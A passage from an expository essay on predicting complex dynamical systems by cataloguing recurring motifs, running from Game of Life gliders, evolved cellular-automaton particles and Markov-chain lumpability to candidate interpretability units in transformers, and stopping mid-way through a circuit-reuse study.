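# Cataloguing recurring motifs to predict complex dynamical systems

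## Recurring structures as a shortcut to prediction

Cataloguing motifs is a way to predict systems that are too complicated to predict from their basic rules. A motif is a structure that recurs within or across systems often enough that one name and description can cover every occurrence, such as a vortex in a flowing liquid or a small wiring pattern among genes. A catalogue lists motifs with their properties and, where known, their interaction rules, which describe what happens when two or more motifs meet or act together. The hope is that a good catalogue will let people make forecasts (predictions that can be scored against later observations) without tracking everything the system does at its lowest level. Researchers who study neural networks have begun to compile such catalogues for the internal components of AI models.

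All of these are dynamical systems. Math Insight's *Dynamical system definition* formally defines one as a set X of possible states, a set T of times, and a rule R : X × T → X that takes a starting state and a time and returns the state at that time. Time can be continuous, as it is for the weather, or advance in separate steps. The rule can also involve chance, in which case solutions are probability distributions, according to Complexity Explorer's glossary entry *dynamical system*.

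### The Game of Life and its glider

The Game of Life is a dynamical system simple enough to run with counters on a checkerboard. The mathematician John Horton Conway devised it, and Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, brought it to a wide audience. It belongs to the family of cellular automata, grids of cells that all change together, step by step, according to the states of their neighbors. In Life the grid is an infinite plane of squares, each either live or dead, and each square has eight neighbors, counting diagonals. At every step, or tick, three rules apply to all cells at once:

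- A live cell with two or three live neighbors stays alive.
- A live cell with fewer than two or more than three live neighbors dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive.

Conway tried out many rules before settling on these, because he wanted behavior that was hard to foresee. A random starting position typically produces a burst of disorder that settles into small separate patterns, as Brown, Karpovich and colleagues (2023), in *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic*, describe. Some of these never change, such as the block, a two-by-two square. Others repeat in place, such as the blinker, a line of three cells that flips between horizontal and vertical. A few repeat their shape but end each cycle somewhere else, and the best known of these is the glider. Here is its cycle, with live cells as # and dead cells as dots:

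```
tick 0    tick 1    tick 2    tick 3    tick 4

. . # .   . # . .   . . # .   . . . .   . . . .
# . # .   . . # #   . . . #   . # . #   . . . #
. # # .   . # # .   . # # #   . . # #   . # . #
. . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . # .   . . # #
```

A reader can check any cell by hand. At tick 0 the topmost live cell has only one live neighbor, so it dies. The dead cell to its left has three live neighbors, so it comes alive. By tick 4 the original shape is back, one cell to the right and one cell down.

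One way to find where this glider will be after 400 ticks is to apply the rules to every cell at each tick. The glider's whole route fits in a square 103 cells on a side, so a program that updates the full square performs 103 × 103 × 400, or about 4.2 million, cell updates, and must count eight neighbors for each. A program that follows only the five-by-five patch around the glider still needs 10,000 updates. The other way is to use the glider's catalogue entry, which lists it as returning to the same shape every four ticks, one cell further along the diagonal. Since 400 ÷ 4 = 100, the glider will be 100 cells to the right and 100 cells down, in its starting shape. At tick 402 it will have the shape shown for tick 2, again 100 cells along each way. The two methods agree exactly, and the second takes one division for 400 ticks or four million. However, it works only if the glider's path is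 empty; predicting what happens when the glider runs into something also requires an interaction rule.

This shortcut does not work for every small pattern. The R-pentomino also has five cells, and Conway followed it for 460 ticks without seeing it settle. (Richard Guy noticed the glider in 1969, at generation 69, while Conway's group was tracking the R-pentomino by hand, according to ConwayLife's *Glider*.) Gardner reports in an addendum that Gary Filipski and Brad Morgan later established that the pattern settles only after 1,103 ticks. It leaves eight blocks, four beehives, three other still patterns, four blinkers and six gliders moving outward. From then on, the catalogue gives the entire future with almost no further computation. Before then, a person who knows only the entries for blocks and gliders still has to run the rules.

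### When a higher-level pattern is real

The rules of the Game of Life define only cells, which do not move, so one may doubt whether a glider is a real thing or just a convenient way of talking. Dennett (1991) addressed this question in *Real Patterns* while working on a harder one, whether beliefs exist. His answer provides the basic justification for cataloguing anything.

Dennett's argument starts from six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. One program printed them all as a row of alternating black and white bars, but with different amounts of random noise. The surest way to send such a picture is to state the color of every dot in turn, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this the bit map. A nearly clean picture has a shorter description, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for the following dots." Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of 900 positions, so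 nine wrong dots would add only about 90 bits to the description of the bars. In the noisiest picture, listing the exceptions takes up all the bits saved by describing the bars, and no description is shorter than the bit map. Dennett therefore counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description.

An exact copy is often unnecessary. The description "bars with 25% noise" is even shorter, and someone who uses it to bet on the next dot will be wrong a quarter of the time but still win much more than they lose. Dennett imagines two bettors, Jones and Brown. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown errs less often but works harder on each bet. Both make money. Which pattern is better depends on how hard the calculation is and how dangerous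 a mistake would be. The betting matters to the argument because a short description could fit existing data by chance, and only success in predicting new data rules that out.

In the Game of Life, a person who thinks in gliders can predict large configurations "sketchily and riskily", in Dennett's words, without computing the cells. Stray debris can upset these predictions, so they need a qualifier such as "usually" or "provided nothing encroaches". Dennett also imagines a configuration of trillions of cells that works as a computer and plays chess. Working out its next move from the cells requires updating all of them through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who knows that it plays chess can instead guess the move by looking for a good one, though the guess will be wrong whenever the program plays badly.

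If Dennett is right, there may be no single correct catalogue of motifs. He holds that two people can find different patterns in the same data, disagree about which parts are noise, and even make opposite forecasts in an important case, yet both predict far better than chance over the long run. On his view, there may then be no deeper fact that makes one of them right.

In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, the philosopher of physics Wallace (2024) accepts most of this but finds a gap. Wallace's version of the criterion ties a pattern's reality to the explanatory and predictive success of theories that include it. It is then unclear what the word "real" adds, since a scientist who uses the pattern without ever calling it real does exactly the same science. If usefulness is the whole test, gliders and even solid matter start to look like useful fictions.

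Wallace's repair relies on mathematics. A box of fluid a few centimeters across holds roughly 10²⁴ atoms, and a full description needs six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity. Yet a small set of quantities derived from those atoms, such as density and temperature across the box, approximately obeys its own equations, so the fluid's behavior can be predicted without tracking the atoms. Whether such a set exists is a fact about the system and doesn't depend on whether anyone finds it useful. The glider passes this test because, in empty space, its present position, heading and phase determine its later ones without further information about cells. This standard is more demanding for a catalogue than compression alone, since the entries must carry enough information to determine their own future. Wallace hesitates to extend the account beyond physics to sciences whose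 theories mix mathematics with ordinary language, as most current descriptions of neural network components do.

### Three kinds of forecast

How good a catalogue has to be depends on what its user wants to forecast. The hardest thing to forecast is an exact trajectory, the full state of the system at each moment. In *Climatic Predictability*, the meteorologist Lorenz (1975) explains why this fails for weather. Two nearly identical states of the atmosphere drift apart, and in the models of the time small errors doubled roughly every two to four days. At three days per doubling, an error grows about a thousandfold in a month. Better instruments help only to a limited extent, because errors in motions too small to observe reach full size within a fraction of a day and then spread to larger motions. Lorenz put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at a few weeks.

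Lorenz defines climate as the statistics of many atmospheric states over a long but finite period. These statistics can remain predictable even when the daily sequence of weather is not. A slowly changing factor, such as sea surface temperature, may shift the averages for a whole season. Lorenz also distinguishes between asking how the statistics will change over time and asking how they would differ under a changed condition, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. An answer to the second question is useful even to someone who cannot say whether the condition will occur.

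A forecaster can also predict only which of several outcomes will occur. Sommerer, in *The End of Classical Determinism*, uses the example of a particle that moves with friction in a landscape with two valleys. The particle must come to rest in one of them, and a forecaster can predict which one without knowing the path. The starting conditions that lead to a given valley form its basin of attraction. The outcome is easy to predict for starting conditions well inside a basin and harder to predict near the boundary. In this example the boundary is a smooth curve, so measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely cuts the number of uncertain cases to a tenth.

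Other systems are much harder to predict. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) showed that nonlinear systems with several possible final states commonly require very accurate starting information. They measured this sensitivity with an exponent, α, where the share of doubtful cases shrinks as the error raised to the power α. The smooth boundary has α = 1. With α = 0.1, a tenfold gain in precision removes only about a fifth of the doubtful cases. A less detailed forecast is therefore not necessarily easier. Outcomes in Life can also be hard to predict, although its starting positions involve no measurement error. In Gardner's list of the fates of straight rows of live cells, five in a row become four blinkers, and nothing about that row indicates that six will die out. Seven end as four beehives, and ten turn into an oscillator that repeats every 15 ticks.

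### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Inside the network, each token position has a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The stream passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the numbers and adds the result back in. Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons do most of this computation. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each position up to and including the current one, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the current position's stream. An MLP neuron works at one position only. It computes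 a weighted sum of the numbers there and, if the sum is large enough, adds its own fixed pattern, scaled up or down.

A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity (a particular combination of numbers that rise and fall together) that appears to stand for one concept. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a given behavior. Ablation means disabling a component to see how the network's behavior changes.

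The text "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is". A model that gets this right might have a feature for plural subjects that is active at "keys". An attention head might then carry this information to "cabinet", where later neurons use it to raise the probability of "are". Those components would form a circuit. If ablating the head made the model write "is", that would be evidence that the head matters for agreement, at least in sentences like this one.

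### Why exact computation does not settle the matter

A transformer is easier to study than the atmosphere in one respect, because there is no measurement error. Anyone who has the network's weights (its numerical settings) can compute its response to a given text, and can repeat the run exactly by fixing the random choices. Prediction is still hard because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of just 20 tokens, and real prompts can run to many thousands of tokens. The Game of Life has the same problem. A ten-by-ten patch of cells has about 10³⁰ possible starting positions, and for some questions about Life no general shortcut can exist.

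Many of the inputs that matter are also unavailable in advance, such as messages that people have not yet written and web pages that do not yet exist. When a model acts as an agent, some of its later inputs result from its own earlier actions, so letting it act may be the only way to obtain them. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to predict statistics, such as how often it will give dangerous advice, or outcomes, such as whether it will refuse a type of request, on inputs that nobody has run, and rarely needs the exact text of a future reply.

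A library of components could help here if the components behave on new inputs as they did on the inputs researchers examined. Gliders certainly do. The rules of Life are the same in every cell, so a glider that crosses one stretch of empty space will cross any other. An attention head also has fixed weights, but its contribution depends on the text, and a description such as "tracks plural subjects" summarizes only the cases someone tried. That description has the least support on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from those used to train or examine the model, and a forecast would often be most useful for these inputs.

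## A complete catalogue that predicted results: particles in cellular automata

A catalogue entry for a glider predicts its path only while nothing is in the way. To forecast a whole system, a catalogue must also cover the background, every other moving structure and every collision. Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998) compiled such catalogues for ten one-dimensional automata in *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata*. They then used only the catalogues and some measured frequencies to predict how often each automaton would succeed at a task. Seven of the ten predictions were within two percentage points of the true rate.

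### Automata evolved for two tasks

Each automaton is a ring of 149 cells, and each cell is either 0 (white) or 1 (black). A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of the three cells on each side. These seven cells can form 2⁷ = 128 patterns, so a table listing the next state for each pattern specifies the automaton.

The researchers set two tasks. In density classification, every cell should end up as 1 if the random starting row has more 1s than 0s, and as 0 otherwise. In synchronization, the whole ring should end up alternating between all 0s and all 1s, whatever the starting row. The automaton has 298 steps to finish, and its performance is the share of 10,000 random starting rows on which it succeeds.

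Either task is trivial for a program that can inspect the whole row. They are hard here because information travels at most three cells per step and no cell controls the others. Obvious rules fail. If each cell adopts the majority state of its neighborhood, blocks of 0s and 1s form and then stop changing. *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, by Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, reports that this rule's measured performance on density classification was zero. For synchronization, a simple rule turns a cell to 1 when all seven cells in its neighborhood are 0, and to 0 otherwise. Regions then alternate between 0s and 1s, but neighboring regions may be out of step. *Evolving Globally Synchronized Cellular Automata*, by Das, Crutchfield and colleagues, reports that this rule succeeded on 54% of starting configurations with 149 cells and 2% with 999.

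The 2¹²⁸ possible tables are far too many to try, so the researchers searched them with a genetic algorithm, a method modeled on natural selection. For synchronization, Das and colleagues began each run with 100 random tables and scored each on 100 starting rows. They copied the best 20 into the next generation and filled the other 80 places by splicing together pairs of those 20 and flipping two bits in each result. After 100 generations, 20 of 100 runs had produced an automaton with perfect measured performance. Density classification was harder. In 280 of 300 runs, Crutchfield and colleagues got automata that expanded long blocks of one color, a strategy that works poorly on larger rings. Only nine runs produced anything more sophisticated.

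Nobody designed the successful tables, and reading their entries does not reveal how they work. Crutchfield and colleagues compare trying to understand a table this way to using the motion of electrons in a pocket calculator's circuits to explain how it computes square roots.

### Domains, particles and the filter

The researchers sought a better level of description using computational mechanics, a framework that Crutchfield and James Hanson had adapted to cellular automata. It first identifies regular domains, which are background regions filled with one simple pattern that the automaton's rule preserves. Formally, a domain is a set of rows that a machine with finite memory can recognize and that the rule maps onto itself, possibly after several steps. The best synchronizing automaton, called sync5, has two domains. In the synchronized domain, rows of all 0s alternate with rows of all 1s.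 In the zigzag domain, rows of repeated 0001 alternate with rows of repeated 1110, shifting sideways to form jagged diagonal stripes.

A particle is a boundary between domains that stays narrow and regains its shape at regular intervals, usually after moving some distance. The glider is a particle whose background is empty on all sides. In sync5 the background is patterned and flashes, which makes the particles harder to see.

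A filter solves this problem by scanning each row from left to right and tracking which domain the cells fit. It outputs white while the cells continue the current pattern. When a cell breaks the pattern, the filter outputs black until it has identified the next domain. Stacking the filtered rows in time order gives a picture in which the domains are white and the particles appear as thin black tracks.

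A person can pick out both domains in sync5 by eye. This is much harder in Rule 18, a simpler automaton whose output looks random. Its only domain has a 0 in every second cell and either state in the cells between. Filtering out that domain leaves particles that wander at random and annihilate whenever two meet. Researchers have since automated parts of this work. *Automated Pattern Detection* gives an algorithm for constructing the filters, and *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures* (2018) describes a later approach to finding such structures.

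A random starting row contains much disorder that belongs to no domain or particle. The condensation time is the first step at which domains and particles account for every cell. It averages about 12 steps for dens5, the best of the density classifiers, and 21 for sync5. From then on, the catalogue covers everything that happens except short disturbances while particles collide.

### The catalogue for sync5

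The catalogue lists six particles. Velocities are in cells per step, positive to the right, and the rule allows a maximum speed of three.

| Particle | Domain on its left | Domain on its right | Repeats every | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha | synchronized | synchronized, out of step | – | – |
| beta | zigzag | synchronized | 2 steps | +1 |
| gamma | synchronized | zigzag | 2 steps | −1 |
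| delta | zigzag | synchronized | 4 steps | −3 |
| mu | synchronized | zigzag | 2 steps | +3 |
| nu | zigzag | zigzag, out of step | 2 steps | −1 |

Beta and delta separate the same two domains but differ in the relative timing of the flashing on either side. The same is true of gamma and mu. Alpha, which lasts for one time step, is the boundary between two synchronized regions that flash out of step with each other, the fault that the automaton has to remove.

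The interaction rules complete the catalogue. The particle on the left comes first:

- Decay: alpha → gamma + beta.
- Reactions: beta + gamma → delta + mu (probability 0.84) or nu (probability 0.16); mu + delta → gamma + beta; nu + delta → beta; mu + nu → gamma.
- Annihilations: mu + beta → nothing; gamma + delta → nothing.

### Two faults, worked by hand

Das and colleagues describe how sync5 repairs a ring with two faults, and the catalogue is enough to quantify the repair. Suppose two alphas sit at cells 0 and 40 and both decay at step 0. This example ignores the particles' widths and phases (where each one is in its repeating cycle) and assumes the more likely outcome when beta meets gamma.

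| Step | Outer gamma | Inner pair | Outer beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | beta at 0, gamma at 40 | 40 |
| 10 | −10 | beta at 10, gamma at 30 | 50 |
| 20 | −20 | meet at 20 and become delta and mu | 60 |
| 30 | −30 | delta at −10, mu at 50 | 70 |
| 40 | −40 | delta at −40, mu at 80 | 80 |

At step 40, delta catches up with the outer gamma and mu catches up with the outer beta. Both pairs annihilate, leaving the whole ring flashing in unison. The 40 cells between the alphas have switched to the rhythm of the other 109, so the larger region's rhythm now covers the ring, although no cell measured the size of either region.

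When the regions are closer in size, the contest takes longer. If both are larger than a third of the ring, the outer beta and gamma collide on the far side before delta and mu can reach them. Two more collisions follow, and each makes a new gamma and beta. By the same arithmetic, regions of 70 and 79 cells begin the second round at 61 and 88, so the larger region's lead triples from 9 cells to 27.

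The less likely outcome usually causes only a delay. If the inner beta and gamma in the first example become a nu, the nu drifts left at the same speed as the outer gamma and never catches it. The outer beta and gamma then meet on the far side of the ring just before step 55. If they produce a delta and a mu, the last particles annihilate at step 109. If they produce a second nu, the two nus circle at the same speed forever and this idealized ring never synchronizes.

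### Turning the catalogue into a model

Hordijk and colleagues automated this kind of calculation. Their program places particles on the ring in an arrangement that might occur at the condensation time. From the positions and velocities, it works out which pair will collide first and replaces that pair with the product listed in the catalogue. It repeats this until no particles remain or the time limit is reached. Because the catalogue records the domain on each side of every particle, the program can also determine which domain fills the ring at the end, and so whether the run counts as a success.

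The model makes five simplifying assumptions:

1. What happens before the condensation time matters only through the particles it leaves behind, so the model replaces that period with a random draw of particles.
2. Particles have no width.
3. Only two particles collide at a time.
4. Collisions take no time. In the automaton they can leave several steps of disorder.
5. Where the product depends on the particles' phases at the moment they meet, the model chooses it at random with fixed probabilities.

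### Predicted and actual performance

The ten automata come from two evolutionary runs, one for each task, with five from each run numbered in order of appearance. Hordijk and colleagues averaged results over ten batches of 10,000 random starts for each automaton and for its model.

| Automaton | Actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| dens1 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| dens2 | 0.5145 | 0.5291 |
| dens3 | 0.5487 | 0.5405 |
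| dens4 | 0.6923 | 0.7447 |
| dens5 | 0.7702 | 0.7689 |
| sync1 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| sync2 | 0.3161 | 0.3316 |
| sync3 | 0.5063 | 0.4923 |
| sync4 | 0.9991 | 0.9655 |
| sync5 | 1.0000 | 0.9596 |

The two exact matches are weak evidence, since dens1 does no better than guessing and sync1 never succeeds. The other predictions are more impressive because performance varies widely among the automata and the predictions largely follow that variation. However, the model was tested only on overall performance, so the comparison does not show how often it would be right about a particular starting row.

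The largest error, for dens4, came from a domain missing from the catalogue. Crutchfield and colleagues report that this automaton sometimes produces an extra domain that lasts a long time before dying out. When that domain appeared, the filter treated it as leftover disorder and set the condensation time too late. The model therefore simulated only the last stages, which it got right, and missed the automaton's earlier mistakes.

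For sync4 and sync5, the model's assumptions explain much of the error. The zigzag pattern repeats every four cells, and 149 is not divisible by 4, so the pattern can never fill the real ring without a break. The model misses this restriction because it treats particles as having no width and the background as featureless. As a result, it sometimes ends with zigzag everywhere and records a failure that could not have occurred. Choosing collision products at random also makes the model less accurate. It can create the pair of circling nus described above, whereas the real sync5 synchronized from every start in the test. This second problem does not arise for the density classifiers because each of their collisions has only one possible product.

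The catalogue can also explain why one automaton outperforms another. In the density classifiers that use particles, black and white regions compete in a similar way, with a checkerboard domain in place of the zigzag. In dens4's parent, the boundary with black on its left and white on its right moved right by one cell every three steps, which let some black regions beat larger white ones. In dens4 that boundary is stationary, and Crutchfield and colleagues identify this as the main reason performance rose from 0.595 to 0.691. They also altered the automata's rule tables to suppress the checkerboard. This cut performance to 0.54 in dens4's parent but made no difference in an earlier ancestor that also produced checkerboards. The same catalogued structure can therefore appear in two related systems but affect performance in only one.

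### What had to be measured

The predictions required simulation data as well as the catalogue. Hordijk and colleagues ran each automaton from 10,000 random starts to find which particles were present at the condensation time and how they were arranged. They estimated the reaction probabilities by counting the products of collisions over another 10,000 starts. A single batch of 10,000 is also enough to measure performance directly, so anyone who only wanted the success rate of sync5 could have skipped the catalogue. The exercise tested whether particles and their collisions are enough to account for success and failure. The test was fair because the model's inputs did not include the measured success rates.

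The model's accuracy depended heavily on how it arranged the particles. *Embedded-Particle Computation in Evolved Cellular Automata* (Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell, 1996) presented an earlier version that used the measured frequency of each particle type but placed the particles uniformly at random around the ring. For the automaton later called dens5, it predicted 0.5904, while the actual value was 0.7701. Dens5 works by comparing the sizes of regions, which depend on the distances between particles. The 1998 model used the same particles and collisions but kept more of this information by recording how often each domain or particle followed another along the row, and its prediction rose to 0.7689. Researchers who catalogue turbulent flow face a similar problem when they weight their entries.

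The reaction probabilities also depend on the starting conditions. Das and colleagues found that a beta and a gamma produce nu when the distance between them leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4, and delta and mu otherwise, with no chance involved. If all four remainders were equally common, nu would appear in 25% of these collisions, so the measured 16% reflects the distances that arise from random starting rows. Rows chosen another way could give a different figure with the same particles and rule. A larger ring could also change the numbers, and Hordijk later derived an expression for scaling the models to larger systems in his doctoral dissertation.

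### A limit on the products of a collision

Someone who compiles interaction rules by watching collisions cannot normally be sure of having seen every outcome. For many cellular automata, mathematics removes that doubt. Hordijk, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Upper Bound on the Products of Particle Interactions in Cellular Automata*, proved that the number n of different products from a collision of two particles satisfies

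n ≤ (P₁ × P₂ × Δv) / (T × S)

Here one particle repeats every P₁ steps, the other repeats every P₂ steps, and they approach each other at speed Δv. The pattern of the domain between them repeats every T steps in time and every S cells in space.

The proof counts the ways two particles can meet. Because the automaton is deterministic, the same two phases at the same distance always lead to the same product. If the particles start farther apart by exactly the distance they close while both complete a whole number of cycles, they arrive in the same phases as before and the collision is the same. Only a limited range of distances therefore matters, and counting these for all combinations of phases gives P₁ × P₂ × Δv cases. The domain between the particles rules out many of them. Each particle has to fit the domain's current phase, which leaves one in every T phase combinations, and the gap has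 to hold a pattern that repeats every S cells, which leaves one in every S distances.

For beta and gamma in sync5, both particles repeat every 2 steps and they approach at 2 cells per step. The synchronized domain between them has T = 2 and S = 1. The bound is therefore (2 × 2 × 2) / (2 × 1) = 4, which matches the four remainders that Das and colleagues distinguished. Three of the four cases give the same product, so there are only two products. In another evolved automaton, the formula allowed 14 cases for one pair of particles, and checking them all revealed four products. For one pair in Rule 110, an automaton known for its complexity, the bound reduces 630 combinations of phases to three cases, each with a different product.

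The calculation works only if the catalogue records each particle's correct period. In Rule 54, two particles look the same at every step, which suggests a period of 1. With that period, the formula gives an upper bound of one quarter of a product, which is impossible. The particles' relation to the surrounding pattern takes two steps to repeat, and a period of 2 gives a bound of exactly one. The catalogue therefore has to record this relation as well as a particle's visible shape, because it affects the particle's collisions.

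The theorem limits the number of products but does not identify them, so someone still has to run each remaining case. It covers only collisions between two particles, and only when the domain between them repeats exactly. It therefore leaves out Rule 18, whose domain contains cells that can take either state and whose particles never settle into a cycle. *How local rules generate emergent structure in cellular automata* (2026) describes a different kind of catalogue, which lists all the pairwise couplings that a rule permits. This list can be computed from the rule's table without running the automaton.

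## Choosing the unit to catalogue

A unit is useful for prediction when its next state depends on other catalogued units and not on details the catalogue omits. The particles of sync5 made good entries because, once they had formed, almost nothing else affected the outcome. The main exception was the collision of a beta with a gamma, whose product depends on an exact distance the model left out.

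### The lumpability condition

This requirement has an exact form for Markov chains, which are systems that move from state to state by chance, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. A cataloguer who treats several states as one is grouping them, and it matters whether the groups themselves still behave as a Markov chain. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the condition for this, called lumpability, which Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016) restate in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*. Write φ(x′|x) for the probability of moving from state x to state x′. For any state x and any group Y, add up the probabilities of moving from x to each member of Y:

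p(Y|x) = Σ φ(x′|x), summed over every x′ in Y

The chain is lumpable if, for every pair of groups Yᵢ and Yⱼ, p(Yⱼ|x) has the same value for every x in Yᵢ. In other words, any two states in the same group must be equally likely to move to any given group.

Kemeny and Snell's own example is the weather in the Land of Oz, which has three states:

| Today | Sun tomorrow | Rain tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
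|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rain | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Suppose a forecaster groups rain and snow as bad weather. After either one, the chance of sun is 1/4 and the chance of more bad weather is 3/4. The condition holds, so the forecaster can predict good and bad days without knowing whether a bad day had rain or snow.

Suppose the forecaster groups sun and rain together as snow-free weather. The chance of snow tomorrow is 1/2 after sun but 1/4 after rain, so the condition fails. Earlier days now affect the forecast, although in the original chain only the present day does. The first snow-free day after snow is equally likely to be sunny or rainy, so the chance of snow on the next day is 37.5%. If that next day is also snow-free, it is four times as likely to be rainy as sunny, and the chance of snow on the day after it is 30%.

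The failure also makes forecasts depend on how the days were selected. Over the long run, snow follows a third of snow-free days. Applying that figure to a set of mostly sunny days would predict too little snow, because the true figure there is close to a half. According to *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026), a grouping gives a Markov chain from every starting distribution if and only if it meets the condition. Out-of-distribution inputs pose the same danger for a library of network components, since a rule that averages over hidden details may stop working when the mix of details changes.

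A grouping can fail the condition and still be useful. Atay and colleagues measure the failure by how much knowing the detailed state, rather than just the current group, improves a prediction of the next group. In the Oz example, knowing whether each snow-free day was sunny or rainy would remove only about 3% of the long-run uncertainty about whether it snows the next day.

Adding one distinction can sometimes make a grouping lumpable. Atay and colleagues describe a model in which people copy each other's opinions, with strong ties inside two communities and weak ties between them. Counting the people who hold an opinion separately in each community gives a lumpable description, whereas counting them all together does not. With 50 people in each community, the pair of counts can take 2,601 values, compared with about 10³⁰ possible arrangements of individual opinions.

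The condition is more useful for checking a grouping than for finding one, because the number of possible groupings grows quickly, from five for three states to 115,975 for ten. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) notes that this growth makes the definition of little use for finding groups even in chains of moderate size.

### Causal and computational closure

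The future of many systems depends on their past as well as their present state. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to such systems. They take a detailed process X and a coarser description Z computed from it, and compare two ideal predictors of Z's future. One uses only Z's past, and the other uses the full past of X.

- Z has *informational closure* if the predictor with full detail does no better.
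- Z has *causal closure* if the two predictors draw exactly the same distinctions between situations. Anyone who wants to steer Z can then do so by setting Z, without attending to the details beneath it.
- Z has *computational closure* if merging states of the best predictive model of X gives the best predictive model of Z.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together. When Z depends only on the present state of X, these two kinds of closure also imply computational closure, but the reverse does not hold. If the possible histories of X are sorted by the forecasts they support, the resulting classes form a Markov chain, and lumpable groupings of that chain yield the causally closed descriptions. A grouping that works only from certain starting distributions guarantees only computational closure, and that closure can be lost when the system departs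 from its usual conditions.

One of their examples is a gas of 40 molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks one molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with a fixed probability. There are about a trillion ways to assign the molecules to chambers, but only 41 possible counts for the left chamber, and the probability of each next count depends only on the present count. The count has all three kinds of closure because the molecules are interchangeable.

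A closed unit is worth cataloguing for forecasting only if it also bears on something the forecaster wants to know. Pure noise is closed, since no amount of detail helps to predict it, and so is a quantity that never changes, but closure alone does not make either worth cataloguing.

### Candidate units in neural networks

The numbers inside a transformer, taken together, are closed in a trivial sense, because the input text and the weights determine all of them. A library needs a shorter description, so it has to omit something. Its units could be parts of the network, which most work on language models has used, or patterns of connections, like the wiring patterns that biologists list for gene networks because they occur more often than expected by chance.

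**Attention heads and MLP blocks.** Attention heads and MLP blocks (all the MLP neurons in one layer) are parts of the architecture, so finding them takes no extra training, and a model has few enough of them to list. However, one mechanism can extend over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small language model. One head attends mostly to the previous token, and researchers would normally credit that behavior to the head. But the weights responsible for it are also substantial in other heads of the same layer, so a catalogue entry for the one head would miss part of the mechanism.

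**Neurons.** Researchers have often rejected neurons as units because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" and looked for the circuit, or set of units, that made it prefer "does" to "do". The preference should remain when every unit outside the circuit is held at its average activity, and disappear when the units inside are held at theirs instead. About 200 neurons came close to passing both tests, roughly matching sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP block, and using the activity of the neurons inside it instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons are also part of the model itself, so describing the model with them introduces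 no approximation error.

**Sparse autoencoder and transcoder features.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A transcoder does the same for the computation of an MLP block. Both can separate concepts that share neurons, but they leave part of the activity unexplained. The features also depend on the dictionary's size, because a larger dictionary tends to split a broad feature into narrower ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues enlarged their transcoders from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number in use grew almost in proportion. A catalogue of such features therefore has no natural length, whether or not its entries recur in separately trained networks.

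**Parameter components** are parts of the network's weights rather than its activity. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix into simple pieces that each read one direction of activity and write one direction. They trained the pieces so that only a few are necessary on any input and the rest can be switched off, fully or partly, in any combination. This resembles closure because the omitted details must make no difference.

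In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about 205 pieces were necessary at each token, out of roughly 10,000 in use. The number in use stayed about the same when Bushnaq and colleagues allowed eight times as many. However, the necessary pieces alone predicted text only about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training. The method also only partly met its central requirement. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal would change the output most, the change was 0.8 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160, where zero means no change. They argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but it remains unclear how much hidden detail still matters.

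### Consistency and specificity

A catalogue entry that names the units behind addition is useful only if those units recur from one sum to the next. If the entry is supposed to explain addition in particular, the units should also differ from those behind other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) test both properties, which they call consistency and specificity, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They used six tasks:

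- adding two-digit numbers;
- evaluating Boolean expressions, such as "true and (false or true)";
- indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence like "Ann and Bob met before Ann gave a book to";
- CopyColors, a multiple-choice question about the color of an object in a passage;
- ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science exam questions;
- ARC Challenge, a harder set from the same source.

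The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. They have 234 to 1,188 components (heads and MLP blocks) and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

For each task, Li and Subramani took 1,000 examples and paired each with a slightly altered prompt that has a different answer. An attribution method then estimated how much each unit contributed to the correct answer. In the main results, the top 10% of units form the circuit Cᵢ for example i, and the task circuit S contains every unit that appears in at least half of these example circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

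reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

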